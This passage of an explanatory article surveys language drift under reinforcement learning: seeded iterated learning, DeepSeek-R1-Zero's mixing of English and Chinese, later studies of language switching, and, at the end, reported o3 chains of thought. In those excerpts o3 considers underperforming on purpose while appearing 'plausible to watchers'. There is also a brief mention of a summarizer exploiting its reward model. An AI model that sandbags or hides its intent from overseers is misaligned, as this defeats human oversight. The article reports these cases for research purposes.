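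The method works in a cycle. The update counts are for the French–English–German game, in which the sender writes the English and the receiver reads it.

1. The researchers start with a student sender and a student receiver, both pretrained on human translations, and copy them to make two teachers.
2. The teachers play the game together for 4,000 updates, with only the German result to guide them. Their score improves and their English begins to drift.
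3. The teacher sender translates a set of French sentences, always writing its most probable words. These translations become a new training set.
4. The student sender imitates them by supervised learning, but for only 200 updates.
5. The student receiver practices with the new student sender for 300 updates while the sender stays fixed.
6. The researchers discard the teachers, copy the updated students to make new ones, and begin again.

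The short imitation stage acts as the limited set of examples, so the student picks up the teacher's more regular habits but has little time to memorize its oddities. To check this, Lu and colleagues compared the two after each cycle. In most cycles, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

The last step resets to the latest student rather than the original pretrained model. When Lu and colleagues reset to the original each time, the task score soon stopped improving. The student can therefore move away from its starting point over many cycles, but only through what it learns in each short imitation stage.

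"Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning" first tested its method on a toy game with objects that had five properties and a fixed vocabulary of 25 words, one for each possible value. Each message was five words in a fixed order, so there was no grammar to lose and only the meanings of words could drift. Under ordinary training on the task, the probability of the correct word for one value declined step by step until a neighboring word replaced it. By the end, the agents communicated more properties correctly than they used words correctly, so some wrong words were conveying the right meaning. Agents trained with seeded iterated learning scored higher on both measures.

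In the translation game, Lu and colleagues trained the sender by backpropagating the receiver's error through the message, instead of using ordinary RL. Training still scored only the German translation, and the English messages drifted. The last column of the table gives the share of messages from which an image-matching network could pick the right photograph out of 20.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Photograph found |
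|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9% |
| Task only | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7% |
| Task plus supervised training on human translations | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning preserved the English score and produced the best German. It led the mixture of task and supervised training, which resembles Facebook's second precaution, by less than a point, but the mixture needs careful balancing. With a tenth of the original weight on human translations, the English score fell to 19.2, and with five times the original weight, the German score fell to 24.6.

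The German score reached only 22.0 when the sender was kept fixed, so changing the English did help with this training method. Seeded iterated learning improved the German score even more without lowering the English score, which shows that the agents could adapt their English to the task without corrupting it.

Here too, the English became more fluent, as measured by its probability under the language model, than it had been before the game, but the photograph score, which measured meaning, did not improve. Some sentences were still nonsense, particularly those with rare words. For a man climbing a rock wall, the sender wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". In a small test with 22 human judges, the task-only agent lost clearly to every alternative. The judges' preferences among the pretrained model, the mixture and seeded iterated learning were not statistically significant.

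The KL penalty did worse in this game than in the picture game. Lu and colleagues penalized divergence from a language model trained on captions, and both the English and the German came out worse than with no penalty. Their explanation lies in the formula. With P for the sender and Q for the language model, minimizing KL(P ‖ Q) is the same as maximizing

H(P) + E_P[log Q],

where H(P) is the entropy, or randomness, of the sender's choices and the second term is the average log probability that the language model gives to its messages. The second term favors good English, but the first favors unpredictable word choices, which encouraged drift. When the researchers dropped the entropy term, both scores rose above those of task-only training, though the English still drifted more than with seeded iterated learning.

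Lu and colleagues also tried stopping the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 steps and returning to ordinary task training. Each time, the English score immediately fell sharply while the task score kept rising. The agents had used well-formed English for many generations but had gained no lasting resistance to drift.

*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), by Lu, Singhal and colleagues, reported a further weakness of seeded iterated learning. Senders trained this way gave lower probability to text that people had written. The mixture of task and supervised training kept senders closer to human text but could collapse late in training. The researchers combined the two methods to reduce both problems. A sender can thus write sentences that a language model scores as ordinary English while becoming worse at predicting what people write, so measured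 drift again depends on whether a language model scores the sender's text or the sender scores human text.

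## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the mixing of English and Chinese

Before RL, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had learned far more from people than the agents in communication games, which had learned little beyond some vocabulary and grammar. The Chinese company DeepSeek built it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mostly Chinese and English. DeepSeek then used RL to train it to solve hard mathematics problems without worked solutions to imitate, and its chains of thought mixed languages. DeepSeek described the model in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues published a revised account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in Nature in September 2025.

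People often cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese as evidence that human language limits a model's reasoning. DeepSeek's direct evidence for this is one experiment on a much smaller model, and the loss in performance was slight.

### Training on answers and format

Developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers before RL, but DeepSeek skipped that stage for R1-Zero. According to the supplement to the Nature article, answers written by people often leave out reflection and checking, so imitating them may keep a model from finding better ways to reason.

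The supplement lists about 80,000 reasoning questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, all in Chinese or English. R1-Zero earned two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting its reasoning between the required tags. Neither reward depended on the language of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because it expected that a model in a long training run would exploit the reward model's errors, as OpenAI's summarizer had done.

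In the prompt template, the researchers told the model to reason first and then answer. They deliberately gave no advice on how to reason, and they did not specify a language. The published template is in English, so if they used it unchanged for Chinese questions, those prompts themselves mixed the two languages.

The training did include a KL penalty, but a weak one. Its coefficient β was 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO estimates the penalty on a word as

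r − log r − 1,

where r is the reference model's probability for the word divided by the trained model's. Take the earlier example, in which an English word falls from 99% to 50% and its Chinese equivalent rises from 1% to 50%. The Chinese word has an r of 0.02 and a penalty of 2.93, and the English word has an r of 1.98 and a penalty of 0.30. The model now writes each half the time, so the average is 1.61, the same as the KL divergence worked out before. Multiplied by 0.001, it comes to 0.0016, which is negligible beside advantages of around 1.

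The reference model also changed, as in the multi-round variant of *DeepSeekMath*. During the 10,400 steps of training, DeepSeek replaced it every 400 steps with the current version of the model being trained. At the next replacement in the example, the new reference gives each word 50%, so r is 1 for both and the penalty is zero. From then on, the penalty applies equally to a return to English and a further move toward Chinese.

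DeepSeek updated the reference model on purpose. According to the supplement, a model can move a long way from its starting point over thousands of steps, and updating the reference gives it room to explore while keeping training stable.

### Higher scores and mixed languages

R1-Zero's main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. In the preprint, its average single-attempt score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. It scored 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each question. The preprint's January 2026 revision gives 77.9% for single attempts, as does Nature Asia's press release on the Nature article.

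The chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek's researchers counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that their number rose to five to seven times the starting count. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In one example from partway through training, the model interrupts a calculation with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The total count of reflective words is hard to interpret because the texts also grew longer, and the researchers don't report a rate per thousand words.

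*DeepSeek-R1* names "poor readability, and language mixing" as drawbacks of R1-Zero and adds that the model's output is often unsuitable for reading. It does not report what share of R1-Zero's answers mixed languages, how many words were in the wrong language, or whether mixing was more common with Chinese or English questions. The researchers tracked the word "wait" step by step, so they could have tracked Chinese words in English reasoning too.

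Some of what the preprint calls "poor readability" was a matter of layout. Its examples are mixed languages and a lack of formatting to highlight the answer. When DeepSeek later filtered the output of another model from the same project, it removed long paragraphs and blocks of code along with mixed languages. A patient reader could have followed a badly laid-out text, unlike the negotiating agents' "balls have zero to me to me".

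Users have provided little evidence of the problem. In *readability and language mixing issues*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user named unakar asked whether anyone had evidence of it, after testing many samples and finding the output "quite normal". The only reply came from someone who was seeing mixed languages. Neither user posted samples or counts. They could both be right. DeepSeek noticed while training R1 that mixing was especially common when the training questions came in several languages, so a person who asks everything in English might rarely see it.

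The supplement suggests that the base model's training data "might be the cause", because the data were mostly Chinese and English. That would explain why the model could use both languages, but not why it mixed them within one answer. A base model with no fine-tuning might already switch languages sometimes, and DeepSeek doesn't report how often this one did so before RL. R1-Zero's mixing could have begun as a fault of the base model that RL didn't correct, or the reward could have made it more frequent. Only the second would be language drift in the strict sense. In DeepSeek's experiment on a smaller model, mixing increased during RL, which favors the second explanation.

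### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

DeepSeek-R1, the model that DeepSeek intended for the public, used the same base model as DeepSeek-R1-Zero and went through several stages of training. DeepSeek took several measures to fix text that was hard to decipher, the first of them before any RL. One was a reward for consistent language, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* presents as the fix.

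DeepSeek began with a "cold start", or supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. R1-Zero generated most of their reasoning. The researchers sampled multiple R1-Zero solutions to each of several thousand questions and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format, discarding repetitive and mixed-language text. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it using these examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also had its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, polish the text and translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

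The second stage was RL on reasoning problems, as for R1-Zero but with the language-consistency reward added. In the third, the researchers sampled many solutions from the resulting model, again discarded wrong answers and mixed-language reasoning, and kept about 600,000. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as factual questions and writing, and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set. A last round of RL covered general requests as well as reasoning. In this round, the reward model for harmlessness scored the chain of thought along with the answer, whereas the one for helpfulness scored only the final summary.

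The third stage resembles seeded iterated learning, except that DeepSeek also filtered most of the mixed-language text out of the examples before training a model on them.

The supplement calls the reason for the cold start "primarily product-driven". Users found reasoning more engaging when it read like a person's first-person thoughts. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often wrote "I". The researchers warn that this style can lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that its vivid reasoning mainly reflects choices DeepSeek made rather than human-like intelligence. R1's human-sounding voice is therefore poor evidence that a human way of thinking remained after RL, because people and a chat model deliberately created much of that voice.

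The researchers also thought they might have lost something, writing that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors". The supplement does not test this. It also describes R1-Zero's exploration as "independent of human priors", which can be true only in the sense that R1-Zero skipped the fine-tuning stage. The supplement says the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, with many traces of reasoning, and that this let it produce plausible solutions for RL to select and improve.

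### The language-consistency reward

The new reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words).

DeepSeek adds it to the reward for a correct answer:

R = R_accuracy + R_language.

If a question is in English and the model writes a 200-word chain of thought with 150 words in English and 50 in Chinese, R_language is 0.75. A correct answer then earns a total of 1.75, compared with 2 if the reasoning were entirely in English. A wrong answer reasoned entirely in English earns 1, as does a correct answer reasoned entirely in Chinese, so consistent English and correctness have equal weight. Switching languages for a quarter of the words increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 25 percentage points.

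GRPO then compares the answers within a group. The table shows four answers to the same English question, with and without the new term, and omits the format reward.

| Answer | Reward without the term | Advantage | Reward with the term | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all English | 1 | +1 | 2.00 | +1.21 |
| Correct, three-quarters English | 1 | +1 | 1.75 | +0.73 |
| Wrong, all English | 0 | −1 | 1.00 | −0.73 |
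| Wrong, three-quarters English | 0 | −1 | 0.75 | −1.21 |

With the term, training still reinforces the mixed answer because it was correct, but it reinforces the all-English answer more. Over many questions, all-English answers become more common relative to mixed ones.

The language consistency reward measures only which language the words belong to, so it can stop language mixing but can't stop English from losing its grammar or its words from changing meaning. An English chain of thought that repeated "to me" two hundred times would get the full reward. So would one that used "punk" to mean "child", as a pair of agents did in the translation game.

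Nature Asia reports that R1 still mixes languages at times and that DeepSeek had optimized it only for Chinese and English. Other reasoning models, including some from other companies, also switch languages.

### The ablation on a seven-billion-parameter model

To find out what the language-consistency reward did, DeepSeek ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system and compares the results. It used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rather than R1 itself. This model is about a hundredth of R1's size and was made by distillation, in which a smaller model, here one of Alibaba's Qwen models, learns to imitate the output of a larger one. DeepSeek trained it by RL for about 5,000 steps, once with the reward and once without it.

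They published the results as curves and did not state the final values, so the scales of the plots give only rough limits.

| Measure | With the reward, compared with the run without it | Range of the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words in the target language | Stable, while the other run gradually declined | 86% to 100% |
| AIME (mathematics) | Comparable | 45% to 62.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Slightly lower | 38% to 50% |

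Without the language consistency reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during training. This is the clearest evidence in DeepSeek's work that RL increases language mixing rather than just failing to correct it. DeepSeek had filtered mixed-language text out of the examples used to fine-tune the smaller model, but this did not keep its language consistent for long once RL began. Similarly, the translating agents' English deteriorated whenever Lu and colleagues stopped their cycle of imitation.

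The change was small, however. If the plot covers the whole curve, about 86% of the words were still in the target language at the lowest point. This figure is an average, so a few chains could have switched completely while many others didn't switch at all. Even so, the mixing was much milder than the garbled text of Facebook's agents or OpenAI's over-optimized summarizer.

### Does consistent language cost performance?

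In DeepSeek's ablation, consistent language lowered performance only in programming, while performance in mathematics was comparable. DeepSeek summarizes this as "a slight degradation in the model's performance", which later writers have repeated as a general finding. DeepSeek gives no figure for the loss. The scale of the programming plot spans 12 percentage points, which includes both the gap between the two runs and any gains they made from training.

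DeepSeek describes one run with the reward and one without, and no repetitions of either. Two RL runs with identical settings usually end with somewhat different scores, because each samples different answers. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether a slight gap between two curves is larger than this variation. The mathematics result has the same weakness, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

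Even if the loss is real, consistent language may not have caused it. The run with the language reward had a second goal, and the way GRPO standardizes rewards can give that goal great influence. If all four answers in a group are correct, they earn the same reward without the language term, and the model learns nothing from the group. With the term, two all-English answers might earn 2 and two slightly mixed ones 1.99. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which is only 0.005 here, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then discourages the two mixed but correct answers as strongly as if they had been wrong, over a difference of one word in a hundred.

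The opposite case, in which all four answers are wrong, could do more harm. The two in consistent English get +1, and training reinforces every token in them, including the mistakes.

Groups in which the answers are all correct or all wrong are common. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, about 44% of groups of 16 answers, the size DeepSeek used in a related run, will be entirely correct. Very hard questions produce groups that are entirely wrong. In both cases, the language reward supplies the whole training signal. Adding any second reward in this way might therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, even one unrelated to language.

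Programming performance may also have fallen because code consists largely of English keywords and invented names. If DeepSeek's word count included them, a model that drafted a program while answering a Chinese question would have lost reward, and it could most easily have avoided this by writing less code in its chain of thought. This would explain a loss in programming and none in mathematics, but it is only a possibility, because DeepSeek does not say how it counted words in code.

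A control experiment could separate these explanations. The researchers could add a reward of the same size for something unrelated to language, such as short paragraphs, and train each of the three versions several times. If programming scores fell by the same amount with this reward, the drop would come from adding a reward of any kind. If they fell only with the language reward, and equally for questions in Chinese and English, it would be more plausible that mixing languages had helped the model.

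Even that result would not show that human language limits reasoning. The ablation compared reasoning in one human language, English or Chinese, with reasoning that used more than one. It included no model that reasoned in a code of its own.

The finished models provide a second, looser comparison. These scores come from the original preprint.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.0% | 79.8% |
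| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,444 | 2,029 |

R1, which DeepSeek had trained to reason in one language, did better than R1-Zero on every test except GPQA Diamond. Its largest leads were in programming, where the ablation had shown a loss. With the later figure of 77.9% for R1-Zero, the gap on AIME shrinks to 1.9 points, less than one problem. R1 had several more stages of training and far more data, so the comparison can't show that consistent language helped. A version of R1 with the same training but no language reward might have scored higher still, but any loss from that reward was small enough for the rest of the training to outweigh it.

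The revised preprint also gives AIME scores for intermediate versions of R1. R1 and R1-Zero started from the same base model, which scored 15.6%. Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable cold-start examples raised the score to 59.0%. That is well below R1-Zero's 77.9%, but this version had not yet had any RL, so the gap doesn't show that human-style reasoning lowers scores. RL with the language-consistency reward then raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished model reached 79.8%.

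DeepSeek's work with smaller models supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters using only RL, as they had with R1-Zero, for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. They then fine-tuned the same base model on the 800,000 examples prepared for R1, from which they had removed mixed-language reasoning. That version scored 72.6% and 57.2%. The examples came from a much stronger model, which probably explains most of the advantage. Still, the results show that the model could learn far more from reasoning written in one language and filtered for readability than it discovered through RL when the reward didn't constrain its language.

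## Language switching in other reasoning models

DeepSeek did not say how often R1-Zero mixed languages, but other researchers have since counted switches in R1-Zero and many other reasoning models. The mixing may be random and persist because the reward does not discourage it. The model may also be returning to the language it was trained on most, or switching to whichever language suits the next step.

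### Switches at each stage of training

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on the MATH-500 problems in English and in Chinese. It counted switches between the two languages, ignoring formulas. On English problems, the reasoning models hardly ever switched. The highest rate was 0.6% of problems, for QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. On Chinese problems, switches into English were much more common.

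| Model | Latest kind of training | Chinese problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and RL on human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and RL on human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
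| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR is the training stage that introduces language mixing. The share of problems with a switch supports this more clearly than the share of tokens does, because the pretrained Qwen model wrote a larger fraction of its text outside Chinese than the finished QwQ-32B did. QwQ-32B also wrote more than three times as much per problem, which gave it more chances to switch. The researchers call their claim preliminary because the RLVR models usually went through other training stages too.

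R1-Zero, the model best known for mixing languages, switched in fewer problems than R1. In the problems where they switched, R1-Zero averaged about two switches per problem and R1 about 16. Li and colleagues suggest that their method may explain R1-Zero's low count. They always took the model's most probable next token, which hides words that a model writes only occasionally. The output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for both, was too rambling for a fair comparison, so these counts can't show whether RL increased R1-Zero's mixing.

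Li and colleagues tracked a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters through further GRPO training. On English problems, the share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. At step 600, mixed responses averaged a score of 0.66, compared with 0.41 for responses in one language. Under GRPO, a gap like this is enough to make mixing more common even if mixing didn't cause the higher scores.

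The researchers write that mixed-language responses did "consistently" better, but at step 1,200 those responses scored 0.56, while responses in one language scored 0.61. The published percentages fit a sample of only 64 responses per version, and if that was the sample size, the 0.61 came from nine responses. This model also mixed languages often on English problems, which is odd because larger models distilled from R1 never did so in the main comparison.

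### Training on questions in five languages

Whole chains of thought can change language as well. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes "cross-lingual collapse", in which a model's reasoning reverts to the language that dominated its pretraining even when the question is in another language. The researchers translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. They trained three small models with GRPO on each translation separately and tracked accuracy and the share of words in the question's language.

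The clearest case was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on Ukrainian questions. Between training steps 100 and 250, English replaced Ukrainian almost completely while accuracy rose sharply. The table shows GSM8K accuracy before and after training, and the final share of words in the question's language.

| Questions | Llama (3 billion): accuracy | Words in that language | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion): accuracy | Words in that language |
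|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 62.0% to 69.4% | 94.1% | 62.1% to 63.4% | 92.9% |
| Japanese | 56.0% to 62.6% | 96.4% | 35.6% to 43.1% | 95.8% |
| Korean | 46.8% to 61.3% | 82.4% | 38.7% to 42.2% | 94.3% |
| Thai | 58.3% to 74.6% | 84.1% | 36.6% to 68.3% | 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | 53.8% to 70.9% | 0.3% | 34.8% to 39.7% | 99.3% |

The third model, OLMo 2, was trained mostly on English, and it shifted to English on questions in all five languages. On Japanese questions, its accuracy rose from 7.2% to 52.6% while the share of Japanese words fell from about 86% to 2%.

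Disorder would not produce such a consistent direction. However, the gains from switching varied widely. Qwen started at about the same accuracy in Thai and Ukrainian, then gained 32 points in Thai, where it switched to English, and only five in Ukrainian, where it did not. Llama gained almost as much in Thai as in Ukrainian while still writing mostly Thai. The two models also collapsed in different languages, so a language's share of the pretraining text can't fully explain the collapse. Chance may matter early on, since a few successful English solutions make further English solutions more likely.

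Harder training problems can trigger the collapse. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, 94.0% of Qwen's words on that test were still Korean. When the researchers added harder problems to the training, the figure was 14.5%. Accuracy on a Korean version of MATH-500 was 46.7% with the added problems and 27.1% without them. Practice on harder mathematics would probably have improved accuracy in any language, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the use of English.

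The researchers also tried a language-consistency reward. In the Ukrainian run, it almost completely prevented the collapse, but accuracy rose less. They described this loss as "much of GRPO's accuracy benefit" in an early version of the paper and as "a modest drop in performance" in the revision. They also tested the Korean models on general-knowledge questions.

| Training of Qwen2.5 in Korean | General-knowledge accuracy | Korean words |
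|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.5% | 71.6% |
| GSM8K with the language reward | 31.0% | 75.2% |
| GSM8K and harder problems | 33.4% | 23.4% |

The language reward restored less than four points of Korean here, with a loss of half a point that could be due to chance. In the third model, a language switch learned on mathematics carried over to other subjects.

### Difficulty, subject and script

Wang, Lange and colleagues found in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) that reasoning models that have finished training also tend to switch to English and Chinese. They tested twelve models: DeepSeek-R1, six smaller models distilled from it, QwQ-32B, three Qwen3 models and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They gave the models logic puzzles in six languages and multiple-choice questions on 18 subjects in 15 languages. The models mixed languages most when the question was in neither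 English nor Chinese. Their final answers were mostly in the question's language, so a user who read only the answer could miss the switch.

Wang and colleagues identified the language of each line of reasoning and calculated the entropy of the resulting shares,

H = −Σ p · log p,

where p is the share of one language. Entropy is zero when every line is in the same language and rises as the languages become more evenly balanced. Because the shares are averages over many questions, the measure can mislead. A model that always reasoned in English about Hindi questions would score zero. A model that reasoned entirely in English half the time and entirely in Hindi the other half would score high without mixing languages in any single chain.

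Mixing, as measured by entropy, generally increased with task difficulty. In mathematics, the 70-billion-parameter distilled model's entropy was 0.11 at elementary level, 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. Gemini's was 0.51, 0.74 and 0.84. The models mixed languages more in science and mathematics than in the humanities or social sciences, although they weren't clearly less accurate in science and mathematics. Some of this difference may arise because lines made up mostly of symbols are hard to assign to a language. Entropy also mostly rose with difficulty in the logic puzzles, which are posed in words and become harder as they involve more characters and more complex logic.

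The researchers then forced three of the distilled models to reason in one script by blocking every token from the others. On Hindi puzzles, forcing Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms. Latin or Chinese characters also improved accuracy on Arabic and Japanese puzzles, and the models did worst on all three languages when reasoning in the language's own script. For English, French and Chinese, reasoning in the native script was about as accurate as reasoning without restrictions, and forcing the other script lowered accuracy.

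The models did no better when allowed both Latin and Chinese characters than when allowed only one of them. If switching languages itself caused the benefit, they should have done better with both. The result fits the simpler explanation that a model reasons best in a language it has practiced a lot. But French and Spanish also use Latin script, so the experiment can't isolate English.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for a cause inside the models. This method converts the values at an intermediate layer into the token the model would output if processing stopped there. In the 70-billion-parameter model, Latin-script tokens dominated the intermediate layers on Hindi puzzles, and Devanagari, the Hindi script, appeared only in the final layers. As the puzzles became harder, the share of Latin script rose both inside the model and in the written reasoning.

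For Arabic and Hindi in three models, the correlations between internal and written script ranged from 0.72 to 0.996. Each was calculated from only seven levels of difficulty, and two quantities that both change steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. A stronger test would be to change the script inside the network and observe the text. It is also unclear how far the intermediate layers work with English words rather than with concepts shared across languages.

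### The cost of staying in one language

To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues blocked English while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on Chinese problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points from 90.6%, a statistically significant drop, but it rose on 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance examination. MATH-500 was originally written in English and the examination problems in Chinese, so the model may do better in the language in which it had seen similar problems.

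This kind of block may itself reduce accuracy, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. It forces the model away from its most probable word, and this model had learned to reason with English available.

They also tested single switches by blocking one that the model was about to make, or forcing one where it was undecided, and comparing the final answers. Of the 2,670 such switches in their data from the examination problems, about 76% made no difference to whether the answer was correct, 14% turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 10% did the reverse. Any change of wording can send a long chain of thought in a new direction, so a fair baseline would replace words with synonyms in the same language.

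Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict which language switches would help, and used it to force or block switches. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 points on the examination problems, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 across five divisions of the data. These results support the claim that some switches help, which is weaker than the researchers' description of language mixing as a "deliberate strategy". Most switches had no effect, and choosing the useful ones required a second network.

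Training a model to use one language is a better test of how the restriction affects performance than blocking words afterwards. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models with one to eight billion parameters on reasoning puzzles in 11 languages. One version of each model had to reason in English and another in the language of the question. A correct answer earned a bonus worth half the main reward if the reasoning was in the required language. Wrong answers earned no bonus, unlike in DeepSeek's scheme.

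The versions trained to use the question's language did so 94.9% of the time. On average, they scored 1.3 to 4.1 points lower than the English versions, depending on the model. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese. It reached 6.6 points when a single model was trained on all 11 languages, and exceeded ten points for some combinations of model and language. Dobler and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. Still, most of the gap seems to depend on how proficient a model is in the language, and training in that language can keep it small.

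Every run in that study rewarded the use of some language, so the study can't show which language the model would reason in without such a reward. According to another paper, *AdaMame* (2026), when GRPO rewards only correctness, the model defaults to whichever language gives the highest accuracy, typically English. These 2026 results extend the earlier work to more languages and somewhat larger models, but even a model with eight billion parameters is far smaller than R1.

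### A test in which reward followed Chinese

In most of these experiments, English was both the dominant language and the more successful one, so either its dominance or its success could explain the drift. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, separated these explanations by deciding in advance which language would succeed. They fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 4 E4B, on science questions labeled A or B. In training examples with English reasoning, the model answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, while in those with Chinese reasoning it did the opposite.

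They then trained the model by RL on B questions alone, rewarding only the final answer. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| B questions: reasoning in Chinese | 42% ± 9 | 97% ± 2 |
| B questions: correct | 38% ± 8 | 87% ± 6 |
| A questions: reasoning in Chinese | 40% ± 5 | 95% ± 4 |
| A questions: correct | 55% ± 7 | 11% ± 6 |

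Chinese reasoning rose by 55 points on both kinds of question, far more than the variation between runs. Reward can therefore change the language of a chain of thought without scoring it, and can shift the language toward Chinese as readily as toward English. Because the researchers built the link between language and success into the model, the experiment doesn't show how often such links arise naturally.

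The A questions complicate the idea that switching languages is a useful choice, because a language that helps on the training questions can spread to questions where it does harm. The model had learned to refuse the A questions when it reasoned in Chinese, yet it began reasoning in Chinese on them too, and its accuracy collapsed.

### Human code-switching and the direction of drift

Bilingual people also alternate between languages within a conversation, which linguists call code-switching. They do it to fill a gap in one language's vocabulary, to be more precise or to save effort. Li and colleagues found similar patterns in QwQ-32B-Preview. In a Chinese sentence about division by zero, the model wrote the English word "undefined", which takes one token. The two Chinese alternatives take two tokens each, and one of them can also mean "meaningless". The model also used English technical terms,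 such as "Pythagorean identity", in Chinese sentences.

Other switches look more like habit. The model ended Chinese solutions with the English heading "Final Answer", which Li and colleagues think it may have picked up from fine-tuning examples. It sometimes changed language completely when it got stuck, but often still failed to solve the problem.

People usually code-switch with listeners who know both languages, and they can stop when a listener doesn't. Under RLVR, no listener affects the reward. The Llama model trained on Ukrainian questions came to reason in English whether or not the person asking could read it. This still counts as language drift in Sullivan and Koller's sense, because people seldom answer a Ukrainian question in English. But the model still uses ordinary English grammar and word meanings, so an English speaker or a translation program can make its reasoning readable.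 By contrast, a reader couldn't use a dictionary to learn that a pair of translating agents used "punk" to mean "child".

A KL penalty also treats the two kinds of movement very differently. Barzdukas and colleagues used one with β at 0.04, and the model still moved almost entirely to Chinese. It already wrote fluent Chinese, so once a chain of thought had begun in that language, the later words could be about as probable as before. The penalty then falls mainly on the choice of language. For B questions, that cost is roughly

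0.04 · log(0.97 / 0.42) ≈ 0.03,

while the average reward for correct answers rose by 0.49. An invented shorthand would incur a cost at every word. If each of 100 words had become 50 times as probable as at the start, the penalty would be 0.04 · 100 · log 50, or about 15.6. Reward can thus move a model between human languages it already knows very cheaply, while a private code would have to earn far more than a correct answer is worth.

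Dobler and colleagues used no KL penalty, in line with several recent training recipes, which removes this difference. But a model must still produce a way of writing before reward can reinforce it. For that reason, Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in the question's language only where the model already used that language in at least 2.5% of its attempts. A model pretrained on human text will produce English far more often than an unfamiliar code, so English starts with a large advantage.

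## Strange wording in OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and six explanations

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote its chains of thought mostly in English words, but sometimes combined them in ways an English speaker can't follow. The best-known passages come from a study that OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published in September 2025. The next month, *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reprinted several of them and proposed six possible causes. 1a3orn is a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a discussion site where researchers and amateurs have argued over these passages at length.

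### What o3 and GPT-5 wrote

In one chain of thought, o3 considers giving poor answers on purpose and writes, "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers". The only unusual word is "watchers", which seems to mean people who might read its reasoning. Another passage is unreadable: "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", followed by ten or more repetitions of similar words. Elsewhere, when o3 has to state whether it deliberately underperformed on a test, it repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" over and over, writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then returns to the question in plain English.

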